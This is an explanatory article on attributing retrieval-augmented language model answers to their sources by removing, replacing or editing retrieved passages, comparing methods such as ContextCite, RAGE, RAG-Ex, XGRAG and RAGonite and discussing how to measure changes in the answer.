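# Explaining retrieval-augmented answers by removing or altering the retrieved text

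## What the method asks about a retrieved answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches text and a language model answers a question with that text in its prompt. The model can then use information beyond what it learned in training, such as yesterday's news or a company's own files, and it tends to make things up less often. But the answer becomes harder to trace to its source. A reader sees one fluent sentence and cannot tell which of ten fetched passages produced it, or whether any of them did. A fairly blunt way for researchers to find out is to remove or change some of the passages, run the model again, and see what happens to the answer.

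### How a RAG system arrives at an answer

When a user asks a question, a retrieval model scores the documents in an index by their relevance to it and keeps the best few, in ranked order. The system then combines the question, the retrieved passages (with markers between them) and an instruction to answer from the supplied text into a single prompt. The language model receives only that prompt. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, built a tool for explaining answers that follows this pattern, using a standard keyword-based search method and a small open model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

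The context is all the retrieved text in the prompt, and a passage is one retrieved piece of it. A source is whatever unit an experimenter chooses to remove or alter, which can be a whole passage, a sentence or a single word.

The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the part of the answer already written. The system picks one token, appends it and repeats. A useful consequence is that the model assigns a probability to any answer whatever, including one it would never have written itself. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

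$$P(R \mid Q, S) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, Q, S)$$

Here R is the answer, made up of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, Q is the question, and S is the set of sources in the prompt. The probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Long answers get very small probabilities even when each token is likely. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.005. Many researchers therefore use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

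To get this number for an existing answer, the experimenter feeds the answer's tokens to the model one at a time and records the probability the model assigns to the next one, even if the model would have generated a different token. This is called teacher forcing. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to take the answer the model gave with the full, unaltered context and score it under many different sets of retrieved documents. The score, v(S), measures how strongly the model produces that original answer when it has only the sources in S.

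A high v(S) means that the model is likely to write these words, whether or not they are true, so a false answer can easily have a probability of 0.9.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

The question "Which passage is this answer from?" has two meanings, which are often confused. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed that two research fields were using "attribution" for different things, and named them corroborative and contributive attribution.

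Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support an answer. It checks whether a source contains the answer word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it. Because this test compares only the answer and the source, the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model, as Worledge and colleagues point out.

Contributive attribution names the sources that caused the model to give its answer, so the attribution depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues first define it for training data, where the comparison is with a model trained without the source in question. In an appendix they extend the definition to text in the prompt, where the comparison is much simpler because it is with the answer the same model would have given without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues focus on this second comparison in their paper. Their method, ContextCite, scores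 each source using a few dozen runs of the model with random parts of the context removed.

The two kinds of attribution differ most clearly when a model misreads a source. In May 2024 Google told users, in one of the AI Overviews that its search engine composes from web pages, that Barack Obama was the first Muslim president of the United States. According to The National's *Google takes down incorrect AI answer* (2024), the summary used as its source an academic book chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" The title, at least, does not corroborate the claim, because it is a question. But the chapter probably caused the answer, which could be tested by removing the chapter, asking again and checking whether the claim disappears.

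Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of misreading to explain why they chose to study causes. A corroborative method may return nothing for a false statement, which is a useful warning but doesn't show the developer what went wrong. A contributive method returns the misread fact, which the developer can then use to check or correct the statement.

Conversely, a passage may support an answer without having influenced it, because the model learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer without any passages. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) still uses the 2023 terms and applies them to citations. It calls a citation correct if the passage implies the claim, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim.

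The kind of attribution someone needs depends on what they want to do. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses a language model to draft a rental contract. To make sure the contract complies with local law, the lawyer needs corroborating sources, which can come from anywhere. To find out whether the model has borrowed clauses from another state's contracts, the lawyer needs to know what influenced the draft. Removing text and rerunning the model shows only what influenced the answer. The method has worked if it finds a passage the answer depended on, even if that passage is false, irrelevant or malicious.

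### Alter the context, run again, compare

The basic procedure takes four steps:

1. Fix the question, the model and the wording of the prompt, and record the original answer.
2. Alter the context.
3. Run the model again.
4. Compare the result with the original answer.

A perturbation is any deliberate change to the context, such as removing, replacing, duplicating, editing or reordering sources. A perturbation that removes sources is an ablation. The experimenter keeps everything outside the context fixed, so a difference in the result can only come from the perturbation or from randomness in how the system picks tokens. The experimenter can also remove this randomness by always choosing the most likely token or by scoring the original answer with teacher forcing.

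Rorseth and colleagues give an example from tennis. A user asks who is the best among Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the search step returns several documents that rank the players by different measures, such as match wins or weeks at number one. The user expects Djokovic, who has the most Grand Slam titles of the three, but with all the documents in the prompt, the model answers "Roger Federer". The tool then reruns the question with various combinations of the documents. One document, which ranks players by total match wins and puts Federer first with 369, appears in every combination that yields Federer.

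This document also came first in the prompt, so the user next moves it to second place. The model then answers "Novak Djokovic". These changes show that the answer depended on both the document's content and its position, which the user could not have learned from reading the documents, but they do not show who the best player is.

In another of the paper's examples, the explanation resembles an ordinary list of references. The question is how often Djokovic won the Player of the Year award between 2010 and 2019, and there is one document for each year. The model correctly answers five. The tool looks for the smallest set of documents needed to produce that answer and returns five, for 2011, 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2018. The documents that caused the answer are also the ones that support it, as one would hope when a RAG system is working properly.

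RAGE has the model write a new answer each time the retrieved text is altered, then checks whether the wording has changed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the original answer and measure how much its probability changes, which also detects effects too small to change the wording.

### An old idea with a new object

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. If an effect occurs in one situation but not in another, and the two situations differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of the cause.

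Researchers applied this method to neural networks for language well before RAG. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) describes a test that erases words, phrases or internal units of a network and measures how much the network's decision worsens or improves. If erasing something improves the decision, the network had been relying on the wrong thing. A retrieved passage can mislead a model in the same way.

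Two general-purpose tools, LIME and SHAP, made removal popular across machine learning. LIME (2016) switches off random features of one input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which features were on. SHAP (2017) divides credit among features using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with sources in place of features and generated text in place of a classifier's prediction.

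Covert and colleagues showed how much these tools have in common. They gathered 26 existing methods and found that three choices were enough to specify each one:

- how the method removes a feature;
- which behaviour of the model it watches, for instance a predicted probability or the size of an error;
- how it boils the results down to a statement about each feature, for instance by removing features one at a time or by computing Shapley values.

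Any option for one choice can go with any option for the others. The scheme applies to RAG with little change. The features are the sources, and the behaviour is usually the original answer or its probability.

RAG has a real advantage in the first choice because it can run without a retrieved passage, whereas most machine-learning models need all their features. If a model predicts a diagnosis from age, weight and blood pressure, something has to stand in for a missing blood pressure reading. Covert and colleagues list substitutes that researchers have tried, including zeros, default values such as grey pixels, and averages over the feature's possible values. Some researchers instead train a separate model for each subset of features. Each approach defines "without this feature" differently, and the explanation can change as a result. Removing a document from the training data properly would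 require comparing the model with one trained without that document, and retraining a large language model from scratch for every such question is impractical.

A retrieved passage is much easier to remove. A language model accepts prompts of any length up to its limit, so a prompt with four passages is as ordinary an input as one with five, and the model can still try to answer the question with none. The experimenter doesn't have to invent a neutral value or retrain the model, and each comparison takes only one more run. Worledge and colleagues add that retrieved documents come with natural boundaries, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide where each source begins and ends. These advantages shrink as the units get smaller. Removing a sentence may make a pronoun in the next one appear to refer to the wrong person, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn. Still, removal suits whole passages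 better than it suits most of the things researchers first tried it on, which probably helps explain why Abbas and colleagues could call it the dominant approach to context attribution in late 2026.

### Four small cases

Even with two passages, A and B, an answer can depend on them in different ways. Four invented cases cover the main ones. Three are about Suvsambil, a country that Nematov and colleagues made up so that no model could have learned about it in training.

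In the sole-source case, the question is "What is the weather in Suvsambil?" and the answer is "sunny". Passage A reads "The weather in Suvsambil is sunny", and passage B reads "Suvsambil is a mountainous country". Only passage A helps answer the question.

The duplicates case keeps the question and passage A, but passage B now reads "The sun is shining in Suvsambil today". Either passage is enough by itself, so the two are redundant.

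The two-step question is "What is the weather in the capital of Suvsambil?" Passage A reads "The capital of Suvsambil is Savrak", and passage B reads "Weather in Savrak is sunny". The model needs both passages to answer, a case of joint dependence.

In the already-known case, suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?", passage A reads "Paris is the capital of France", and passage B reads "France has a border with Spain". The model answers "Paris" whatever the prompt contains, so passage A corroborates the answer but contributes nothing to it. Real cases are seldom so clear-cut, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when the context overlaps with what the model learned in training.

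The table gives v, the probability of the original answer, for every possible context.

| Case | Neither passage | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole source | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Duplicates | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two-step question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Already known | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last column is the same in every row, so a user who sees only the answer cannot tell the four cases apart, however confident the model was.

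The low value is 0.1 rather than zero because a model with no information can still guess "sunny", which is a reasonable guess about the weather anywhere. The two-step row is also simplified, because a real model that saw only "Weather in Savrak is sunny" might well assume that Savrak was the capital and answer "sunny" with a probability far above 0.1. Nematov and colleagues make that guess harder by adding a document about cloudy weather in a place called Tentak.

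## Ways of altering the retrieved text

The four cases above compare contexts with and without a given passage. An experimenter can alter the context in several ways, which do not all test the same thing. Deleting the passage shows whether the answer depends on it. Replacing it with another passage also shows how the model responds to the replacement, and adding a second copy shows whether repetition alone has an effect. Editing a sentence or a word can show which part of the passage mattered, but such edits introduce other problems.

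### Removing, replacing and duplicating a passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) ran these three operations on the same questions. Their main test used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, a keyword search picked the best five passages from a fixed set of candidates, and Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, answered from them. Jain and Vedam prompted the model to use only the supplied context and to give its confidence, from 0 to 1, and the labels of the passages it had relied on.

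Jain and Vedam then chose one passage per question and ran the question three more times: once without the passage, once with a related but unhelpful passage in its place, and once with a second copy at the end. One question was about the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. The model correctly answered 9,984 when the prompt included a passage on Brown County, Kansas, but answered "Unknown" without it.

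The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly. The last row comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar benchmark.

| Test | Questions | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 200 | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 100 | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |

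In the main test, removing the passage lowered correctness by 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 37.5. Replacing it lowered correctness about as much as removing it in all three tests, so nearly all the harm came from losing the original passage.

These drops are presumably much larger than removing one of the five passages at random would cause, because Jain and Vedam chose passages that were likely to matter. They preferred a passage that the model reported using and that came from an article HotpotQA lists as support for the answer. If there was none, they took any passage the model reported using, then any supporting passage, and finally the top-ranked one.

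They also tested whether the kind of replacement matters. The "easy" replacement was a random unhelpful passage, the "medium" one was the unhelpful passage closest in wording to the question, and the "hard" one was the closest to the passage it replaced. Correctness was 0.354 with all three on about 99 questions, although a near miss might be expected to mislead the model more often than a random passage. This is fairly weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. The sample is too small to reveal a difference of a few points, and the random passages may also have been close to the topic, since HotpotQA supplies each question with distracting paragraphs. None of the replacements was designed to contradict the right answer.

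Duplicating a passage changed some of Qwen's answers, although overall correctness stayed at 0.585. The confidence interval for the change runs from −2.5 to +2.5 points, which is only possible if some answers went from wrong to right and equally many from right to wrong. The model also named slightly different passages as the ones it had used. In a further test on 60 questions, Jain and Vedam put the copy at the front of the context, right after the original, or at the end. Correctness changed on three, four and one questions respectively, so an experimenter who duplicates a passage should at least record where the copy went.

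Experimenters can also reorder whole passages without editing their text. They mostly do this when searching for the smallest alteration that changes the answer.

### Editing sentences and words

*RAG-Ex* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that alters the prompt one word or one sentence at a time and scores each word or sentence by how much the answer changes. Its code offers six kinds of edit.

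| Edit | What happens to the text | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | One word or sentence disappears | The answer needed it |
| Random words | Unrelated words appear in and around a sentence | Noise distracts the model |
| Entity replacement | Random words take the place of names | The answer depended on who or what the text was about |
| Reordering | The words of a sentence change places | The model used the sentence's structure as well as its vocabulary |
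| Antonyms | Words give way to their opposites | The answer depended on what the sentence meant |
| Synonyms | Words give way to others with the same meaning | The answer depended on the exact wording |

The last two edits work well as a pair. If "sunny" becomes "cloudy" in the passage about Suvsambil, a model that relies on the passage should change its answer. If "sunny" becomes "bright", the answer should mean the same as before. When neither edit has any effect, the model probably got its answer from somewhere else.

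An edit can also fail because the passage contains nothing suitable to change. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, ran a program that altered facts in retrieved passages and logged every edit. When asked to change a number in all three passages, the program succeeded in only 6% of cases, because most of the passages contained no suitable number. It swapped names in all three passages in 29% of cases and inserted a negation in all three in 37%. Even when asked to alter just one passage, it succeeded only 41% to 57% of the time. Without such a log, an experimenter would conclude that the model had ignored an edit when the passage had never changed.

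Plain deletion avoids this problem, and people also seem to prefer the explanations it produces. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RAG-Ex, compared the different edits and found that leaving out one unit at a time gave the most intuitive results. The evidence comes from user studies in which people marked the parts of the input they thought were important. The tool's choices matched these marks with an F1 score of 76.9%. F1 combines the proportion of the tool's choices that people had marked with the proportion of the marked parts that the tool found. Users rated the explanations 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness, against 3.98 and 4.04 for a method that uses the model's internal workings.

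But people mark the sentences they would rely on themselves, so agreement with them tests whether a sentence supports the answer more than whether it caused the model to give that answer. If a model had relied on an irrelevant sentence, a tool that correctly identified that sentence would score lower. The evidence is also limited. In their survey of perturbation methods, *Explicabilité par Perturbations pour les Systèmes RAG*, Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) note that Sudhi and colleagues evaluated RAG-Ex on only 100 question-answer pairs, in English and German.

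### Passages, sentences or words

Whole passages are the easiest unit to remove or alter, and testing five of them one at a time takes only five extra runs. But the result is coarse, because a user who learns that the third passage mattered still has to find the relevant line in it.

Using sentences as the units shows more precisely which text matters, and the successor to RAG-Ex takes this approach. It splits up the whole prompt, so it can identify the question itself as important. The drawback is that deleting a sentence can leave a stray pronoun, as mentioned earlier. Suppose a passage reads "Savrak is the capital of Suvsambil. It has a mild climate." If the experimenter deletes the first sentence, "It" may seem to refer to the subject of the previous passage. The answer might then change because the second sentence has become misleading, even if the model never used the first.

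Words are the hardest unit to remove one at a time. Five passages of 90 words each would need 450 runs, and many of the altered prompts would be ungrammatical. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great".

Deleting a single word also seldom makes much difference. *Double Trouble* (2021) measured this in text classifiers. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, deleting one word lowered accuracy by only 3.52 points, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.38 points. The remaining words often carry the same message, so a passage can matter a great deal even if no single word does. The larger drop is hard to interpret, because deleting half the words both removes information and makes the text look strange.

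### Altering a knowledge graph

Some RAG systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are people, places or things and whose labelled links state how they are related. In a graph of a children's story, for example, a link labelled "has occupation" might join Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle to "washerwoman". *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) explained answers by perturbing such a graph instead of the text, and Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, developed the idea further with three operations:

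- Removing a node, along with all its links, tests whether the answer depends on that person or thing.
- Removing a link while keeping the nodes at both ends tests whether the answer depends on that one relationship.
- Renaming a node with a synonym tests whether the answer depends on the exact name.

A link is a complete statement, so deleting it doesn't leave half a sentence behind. However, a graph can contain the same thing twice under different names, such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson". Removing one leaves the other, so the answer may not change. Li and colleagues deal with these duplicates by merging the nodes first. On the story of Goldilocks, their F1 score was 0.71 with merging and 0.41 without.

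On the same story, removing nodes scored 0.71, removing links 0.32 and renaming nodes 0.23. Removing nodes takes out the most information, so its higher score isn't surprising. But one story is very little evidence, and the answer key is flawed. Li and colleagues judged the true importance of each node and link by how similar its meaning was to the model's answer. A node can resemble the answer without having influenced it, so a high score partly reflects how well the method finds text similar to the answer.

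The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' comparison with RAG-Ex across three datasets, where removing nodes scored 0.62 against 0.54 for removing words, and removing links scored 0.52 against 0.34 for removing sentences. Among the tenth of units that each method ranked highest, however, their table shows that removing sentences was right 35% of the time and removing links 22%. This contradicts their statement that the graph method performs better on every measure.

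### What else changes when a passage goes

Jain and Vedam warn that removing a passage also shortens the prompt and changes how the model's attention is spread over the remaining text. They therefore describe their results as showing sensitivity to changes in the prompt and do not claim causation in the strongest sense.

Deleting a passage also moves the later ones up, and that shift alone may change the answer. In the tennis example, moving one document from first to second place was enough to change the answer. Position may matter less in short prompts. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, shuffled passages that averaged 50 to 90 words and found that their influence on the answer depended on their content, with no advantage for those that came first.

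Finally, the altered prompt may be unlike the model's usual input. This is a minor problem when whole passages are altered, but a serious one when individual words are. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on inputs with gaps so that they become familiar. This makes sense when building a classifier, but retraining the model in an existing RAG system would mean explaining a different model from the one that gave the answer.

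A simpler remedy is to replace the removed passage with a placeholder such as "[REMOVED]". This keeps the other passages in their numbered places, but it also shows the model that text is missing, which might make it less likely to answer. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were better at noticing missing text when a placeholder marked the gap.

Irrelevant text also affects a model's answers. Fasolino gave Llama 3.1 8B three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right. The two instructions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model clearly knew many of the answers it declined to give. Replacing the passages with filler would have eliminated every correct answer, mostly because the model was following its instructions.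 *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of how models judge financial filings, also found that filler shifts the judgments. The study measures this shift separately and compares only differences between runs that contain the same filler.

A language model can replace a single word with one that fits the surrounding text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that such replacements kept the input close to normal text. It also found that other ways of replacing words changed which explanation methods ranked best, so a ranking depends partly on how the words were replaced.

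The most convincing check is a placebo, which means making the same kind of change where it shouldn't matter. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, ran this check with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 64 questions that need both a table and a Wikipedia passage. They ran each question three times under each condition. With the full context, the model was right in at least two of the three runs on 63 questions. Without the key passage, that fell to 9. For 59 of the questions, they also ran a version that removed a different passage of similar length instead, and the model was still right on 57.

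Vohra and colleagues chose questions that the model had earlier answered correctly with the key passage and wrongly without it, so the 77.6-point drop in average accuracy is far larger than one would normally expect. The placebo result is more informative because it shows that a shorter prompt and a shift in position did little harm by themselves.

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) reports a similar contrast for smaller deletions. Deleting the correct answer from the context lowered F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 37 to 65 points across twelve comparisons. Deleting an equally long stretch of other text lowered F1 by at most 13 points, and in some comparisons raised it slightly. A drop of 40 points is therefore too large to be explained by the side effects of deleting text, although a drop of 5 points could easily be.

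### What these changes leave out: the search step

All the changes so far are made after the search, so they explain how the language model used the passages but not why the search retrieved them. Deleting one of five passages from the prompt leaves the model with four. If the document had instead been missing from the index, the search would have retrieved the next-best one in its place, and the answer might have stayed the same.

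Removing text also can't reveal anything about a passage that never reached the prompt. Vohra and colleagues used the titles of Wikipedia passages as queries for a keyword search of the body text, and the right passage was missing from the top five results in 389 of 1,463 cases. A wrong answer in one of those cases could be due entirely to the search.

The successor to RAG-Ex explains the search step separately. It removes one word at a time from a retrieved document, recomputes the document's similarity to the question, and compares the new score with the original. The words whose removal lowers the score most are the ones that made the document look relevant. This explains the document's score, but its rank also depends on the other documents' scores.

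Randl and colleagues compared how search models rank passages with how much each passage influences a language model's answer. They tested two search models, three small language models and three sets of questions, with ten passages in each prompt, and estimated influence with approximate Shapley values. Depending on the combination, the search model's top-ranked passage was not among the three most influential for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions, and the most influential passage was not among the search model's top three for 15.0% to 83.0%.

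If the search ranking were unrelated to the passages' influence, the top-ranked of ten passages would fall outside the three most influential 70% of the time. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, this happened between 72.0% and 77.5% of the time with Llama and Qwen, so their use of the passages matched the search ranking no better than chance. With Gemma the figure was about 41%, so the mismatch depends on the language model as well as on the search.

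Randl and colleagues call these two failures "wasted retrieval" and "noise distraction". These names fit only if the search ranking was right, which it often may not be. They found that the search models relied heavily on nouns and names that also appear in the question, so a passage can rank first because it mentions the right person, even if it doesn't contain the answer. A good language model should ignore such a passage. Still, on the two datasets where they could check, correct answers went with closer agreement between search and model more often than not. This is probably because, when the search ranks a useful passage first, the model tends to use it and answer correctly.

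## Measuring how far the answer changed

After running the model on the altered context, the experimenter measures how far the result has moved from the original answer. RAGE compares a new answer with the original, while ContextCite uses the probability of the original answer under the altered context. Each measure misses changes that the other detects, and some commercial models only allow comparing answers.

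### Comparing a new answer with the original

The simplest comparison is exact match, which counts any difference in wording as a change. It works well for names and numbers, as when the answer to a question about Brown County's population changed from "9,984" to "Unknown". But it treats "Federer" and "Roger Federer" as different answers, and paragraph-long answers are rarely worded identically from one run to the next, even if the context hasn't changed.

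Embedding similarity is less sensitive to rewording than exact match. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A good embedding model should score these as nearly identical, even though exact match would count them as different.

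Comparing embeddings can miss a change that matters. "The contract ends on 3 March 2025" and "The contract ends on 3 March 2026" differ by one digit, so their embeddings will usually be very close, although the difference could cost someone a year's rent. In a long answer, one wrong date affects the score even less.

A second language model can judge whether two answers make the same claim. If instructed to check dates and figures, it would probably catch the difference in the contract example. However, the judge makes mistakes, each comparison requires another model call, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show small changes.

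### Scoring the original answer

The other family of measures scores the original answer with teacher forcing, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$v(S) = \log P(R \mid Q, S) = \sum_{t} \log P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, Q, S)$$

The effect of a perturbation is the drop in this sum. The earlier three-token answer, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, has a log-probability of −0.38. If removing a passage lowers the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the sum becomes −2.58, a drop of 2.20. The answer is then one-ninth as likely, since 2.20 is the natural logarithm of 9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by a factor of at least two, which is a log-probability change of at least 0.69.

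Small drops can add up over the many tokens of a longer answer, so some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it dilutes a change concentrated in one word. If the drop of 2.20 comes from a single token in a fifty-token answer, the average drop is only 0.044.

A user may also want to know where one statement in a long answer came from. For a statement that runs from token i to token j, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use

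$$P(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid Q, S, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

which is the probability of the statement given the sources and everything the model had already written.

ContextCite then applies the logit transform, log(p / (1 − p)). Unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, a logit can take any value, so it suits the linear surrogate model that ContextCite fits to these measurements. The table compares the two scales.

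| Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

The two scales are practically the same for long answers, whose probabilities are tiny, but differ a lot for short, confident ones. On the logit scale, a change in probability from 0.9 to 0.99 is larger than one from 0.5 to 0.9, although a user would hardly notice the first change.

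Scoring the original answer needs no judge or embedding model, but it measures the probability of particular words. Suppose that removing a passage would make the model switch from the first radiation-therapy sentence to the second. The advice is the same, but the probability of the original sentence falls, so the passage is counted as contributing to the answer when it affected only the phrasing.

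Keeping the text before a statement fixed can also hide a source's effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from a source in the context. If the experimenter removes that source and scores only the second sentence, the model can still compute the age from the first, so the source seems to have had no effect on the age. Scoring the whole answer avoids this problem, because removing the source makes the first sentence less likely, but it doesn't show which source affected which statement.

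### Models that reason before they answer

The problem is much larger in models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the final response is often a condensed version of the reasoning. If the reasoning already includes "the passage gives the weather as sunny", deleting the passage will barely lower the probability of "sunny". The experimenter therefore has to choose between keeping the original reasoning and having the model reason again.

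In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how much information fixed reasoning can carry. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model chose the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each picked a chain of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times.

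The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the old reasoning was kept, and the increase was usually gradual. So deleted text can still influence the answer through reasoning that never refers to it. The experiment used hints, but there is little reason to expect retrieved passages to behave differently.

Keeping the reasoning fixed takes much less computation, though. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences, remove one unit at a time, and record the average log-probability of the tokens in every later unit. Each removal takes a single pass through the model, which can process all the text at once because it already exists. Regenerating the reasoning requires the model to write it again token by token, many times, because it comes out differently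 each time. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and Macar and colleagues both regenerate the reasoning, and Macar and colleagues generate 100 new continuations for each sentence they test.

If the original reasoning is kept fixed, the score shows whether the model still drew on the passage when it wrote the final answer. Regenerating the reasoning shows whether the model would have reached that answer without the passage. This is usually what people want to know when they ask which passage led to an answer, so regenerating is the better choice if the budget allows it.

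An experimenter can also combine the two families by generating m new chains of reasoning, z₁ to zₘ, from the altered context and scoring the original answer after each one:

$$P(R \mid Q, S) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(R \mid Q, S, z_i)$$

This keeps the precision of probabilities for the answer itself while letting the reasoning change.

Leaving out the reasoning altogether is not a good shortcut. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted two models' reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When the models could continue freely, they still got 28% and 46% of the problems right because they reasoned again in the answer, so this set-up doesn't remove the reasoning. Both scored 0% when they had to complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is", but that tests a much weaker system than the one that gave the original answer.

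Another approach traces the answer back in stages, first to the intermediate text and then to that text's sources. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this with a graph of influences between tokens, because adding up only the direct influences on the answer omits those that passed through earlier generated text. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies the idea to conversations in which a model calls tools, such as a booking system, and restates the tools' results.

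In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. One-step attribution points to the previous message, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. Tracing in stages leads back to the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in a much earlier tool result. Across four models, one-step attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while tracing in stages found 82% to 94%.

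High recall here means that the traces match a plausible account of where the information came from, but it doesn't show that the answer would have changed without those sources. This is because language models wrote most of the answer key, and the strongest versions of the method rely on the model's attention weights (which record how strongly it links one token to another) rather than on removing text.

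### RAGonite, step by step

RAGonite, which Saha Roy, Schlotthauer and colleagues (2024) present in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, is a complete system built on regenerated answers. It answers questions about an organisation's internal wiki from ten retrieved passages, lists and tables. Because it compares texts and needs no probabilities, it also works with closed models. It explains an answer in five steps:

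1. Group passages with nearly the same content into clusters, so that a duplicate can't stand in for a removed passage.
2. Remove one cluster from the prompt.
3. Generate the answer again, m times.
4. Compute the embedding similarity between the original answer and each new one, take the average, and subtract it from 1. The result is the cluster's contribution.
5. After doing this for every cluster, convert the contributions into shares that add up to 100%.

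If a is the original answer and aᵢⱼ is the j-th answer without cluster i, the contribution is

$$c_i = 1 - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{sim}(a, a_{ij})$$

Before computing the similarity, RAGonite puts the question in front of both answers. This gives a short answer some context, but the two texts then always share a sentence, which probably raises the similarities and lowers the contributions.

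Saha Roy and colleagues tested the explanations on questions about 215 public wiki pages, asking each one in English and German. They used the 364 questions for which the search had found the right page, and checked whether the top-scored source came from that page. As a baseline, they ranked the sources by how similar their text was to the answer, without removing anything.

| Questions | Number | Text similarity | Removal | Removal with clusters |
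|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 364 | 77.2% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| English | 192 | 80.7% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| German | 172 | 73.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The full method beat plain similarity by about ten questions out of 364, which could well be chance. Its lead comes entirely from the German questions, and plain similarity did better on the English ones. One likely reason is that the wiki pages are presumably in English, so plain similarity must match a German answer to English text, while the removal method compares two German answers.

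The test also favours the baseline. Like the user studies of RAG-Ex's successor, it checks corroboration, so a removal method would lose a point for correctly finding that an answer came from the wrong page. The 79.9% therefore does not measure how often RAGonite found the true cause. Saha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they used the page as a stand-in because labelling the exact passages behind each answer would have been very difficult.

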